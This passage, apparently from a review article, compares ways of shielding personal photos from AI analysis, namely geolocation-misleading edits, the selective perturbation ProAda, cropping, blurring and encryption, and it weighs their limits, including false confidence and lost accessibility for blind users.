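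Wu and colleagues tested 11 combinations of models and questioning methods on photos from a pool of 1,779. They left out pictures dominated by world-famous landmarks, reasoning that people who post those usually want to show where they are. On the remaining photos, just over 1,000, their edits reduced the average share placed in the right city from 41.2% to 9.9%, while GeoShield reduced it to 19.7%. People rated their edited photos 4.43 out of 5 for quality and GeoShield's 2.53.

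Shi and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion, finding that climate, terrain and vegetation mainly reveal the region, while small local details often reveal the exact spot. Their method, GeoShift, picks a distant place that looks similar and changes the small details to match it. The share of photos located to within 1 km fell from 25.71% to 3.81% for Gemini-3-Flash and from 16.95% to 2.48% for GPT-5-mini. Attackers regained some accuracy by asking for several candidate locations or telling the model to ignore conflicting clues.

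Editing protects photos better than perturbation after upload and over time, because compression can't restore a missing sign. But stronger models may learn to use clues that today's editing systems leave in place. Editing also makes the photo partly false, which would be unacceptable in journalism or as evidence. GeoCloak needs the true location to check whether it has succeeded. If it runs on commercial models, the user has to send the original photo and its location to an outside company, which is the kind of disclosure some users want to avoid. Wu and colleagues also tested a version built on open models that users can run themselves.

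### Blocking some questions and answering others

Photos can reveal many things besides location. In *Answer It or Not?*, Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026) used 200 photos covering 24 kinds of private information, including passports, credit cards, disabilities and tattoos. They wrote ten intrusive questions for each kind and chose 190 harmless ones, such as whether the picture shows a building.

Existing perturbations tend to disrupt all answers. One version of an earlier method, CroPA, blocked 93.8% of the intrusive questions but left only 43.1% of the harmless answers intact. In the new method, ProAda, most steps push the answers to intrusive questions towards "unknown", and every ninth round includes an extra step that pulls the answers to harmless questions back to the originals. ProAda blocked 93.0% of the intrusive questions and preserved 92.4% of the harmless answers. It used only a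 fifth of the intrusive questions and a twentieth of the harmless ones in these steps, so the effect also extends to new questions.

These results come from BLIP-2, the model used to compute the perturbation. On three other models, the answers to intrusive questions changed in only 53.8%, 37.3% and 10.4% of cases, and a changed answer may still reveal something. Rotating the photo cut the blocking rate on BLIP-2 from 93.0% to 62.0%. Bai and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 brightness levels, twice GeoShield's limit, so a small perturbation alone doesn't explain why the protection transferred poorly to other models. ProAda shows that selective protection is possible, but so far only against a model the user has.

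### Perturbation beside other privacy measures

The alternatives differ mainly in whether they remove information from the file, falsify it or restrict who can open it:

| Measure | Hidden from people | Hidden from models | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint perturbation | Nothing | Answers of the models it fools | The whole scene, to any other model |
| Cropping | Everything outside the crop | The same | Everything inside the crop |
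| Blurring a face | Facial detail | Often less than people expect | Body, clothes and setting |
| Covering or removing an object | The object | Mostly the same | Its surroundings |
| Replacing revealing details | The true details | The same | Details the editor missed |
| Access control | The photo, from outsiders | The photo, from outsiders' models | The platform's own analysis and copies made by friends |
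| Encryption before upload | The photo, from anyone without the key | The same | Copies made after decryption |

Blur is the most deceptive of these methods. Oh and colleagues point to earlier work in which recognition models adapted to blurred faces. Covering a face completely is safer, but Rajabi and colleagues note that models for recognising people may still identify someone whose face is behind a black box.

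Privacy settings can keep a photo from strangers, but the platform still has it. Encryption keeps the photo from the platform too, but owners can't recognise their own pictures without decrypting them. Some schemes preserve a coarse thumbnail so that owners can.

If the owner knows which detail is sensitive and doesn't need it in the picture, cropping it out or covering it is better than perturbing it, because this removes the information from the file. Perturbation is better only when the owner wants friends, but not models, to see the detail. It is most useful as an extra protection against bulk analysis, for photos whose exposure the owner could accept if the perturbation failed.

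### False confidence and lost uses

The owner of a photo can't tell when a perturbation has failed, because the photo looks normal and the owner never learns what the analyst's model returned. Testing the photo on one's own model helps only a little, because a stronger model may still succeed where that one fails. GeoCloak has the same limitation, since it can stop once its own model fails.

People who feel protected may also post more photos, which can cancel the benefit. With GeoShift, Gemini-3-Flash placed 3.81% of protected photos within 1 km of their true location. If the risks are independent, posting about eight protected photos from home carries the same total risk as posting one unprotected photo.

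A perturbation that works can also disable services that people want. An owner may no longer be able to search their album for pictures of the dog, and filters for abusive images could miss more of them. Some methods avoid most of this damage. Wang and colleagues found that with one such method, the accuracy of GPT-5's captions fell only from 10 to 9.83 on a ten-point scale, and a filter for unsafe content lost 1.4 points of accuracy. But a photo that a model can still caption accurately still reveals its people and objects, so this method protects little besides the location.

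This protection could most harm blind people who rely on automatic image descriptions. If a perturbation stops a detector from finding anything, a description based on its output will be empty. ProAda separates harmless questions from intrusive ones, but this helps only partly. A blind friend may want to know roughly how old the people in a photo are, which Bai and colleagues class as intrusive, while a sighted friend can just look. The owner could write a description by hand, but the platform can access that too.
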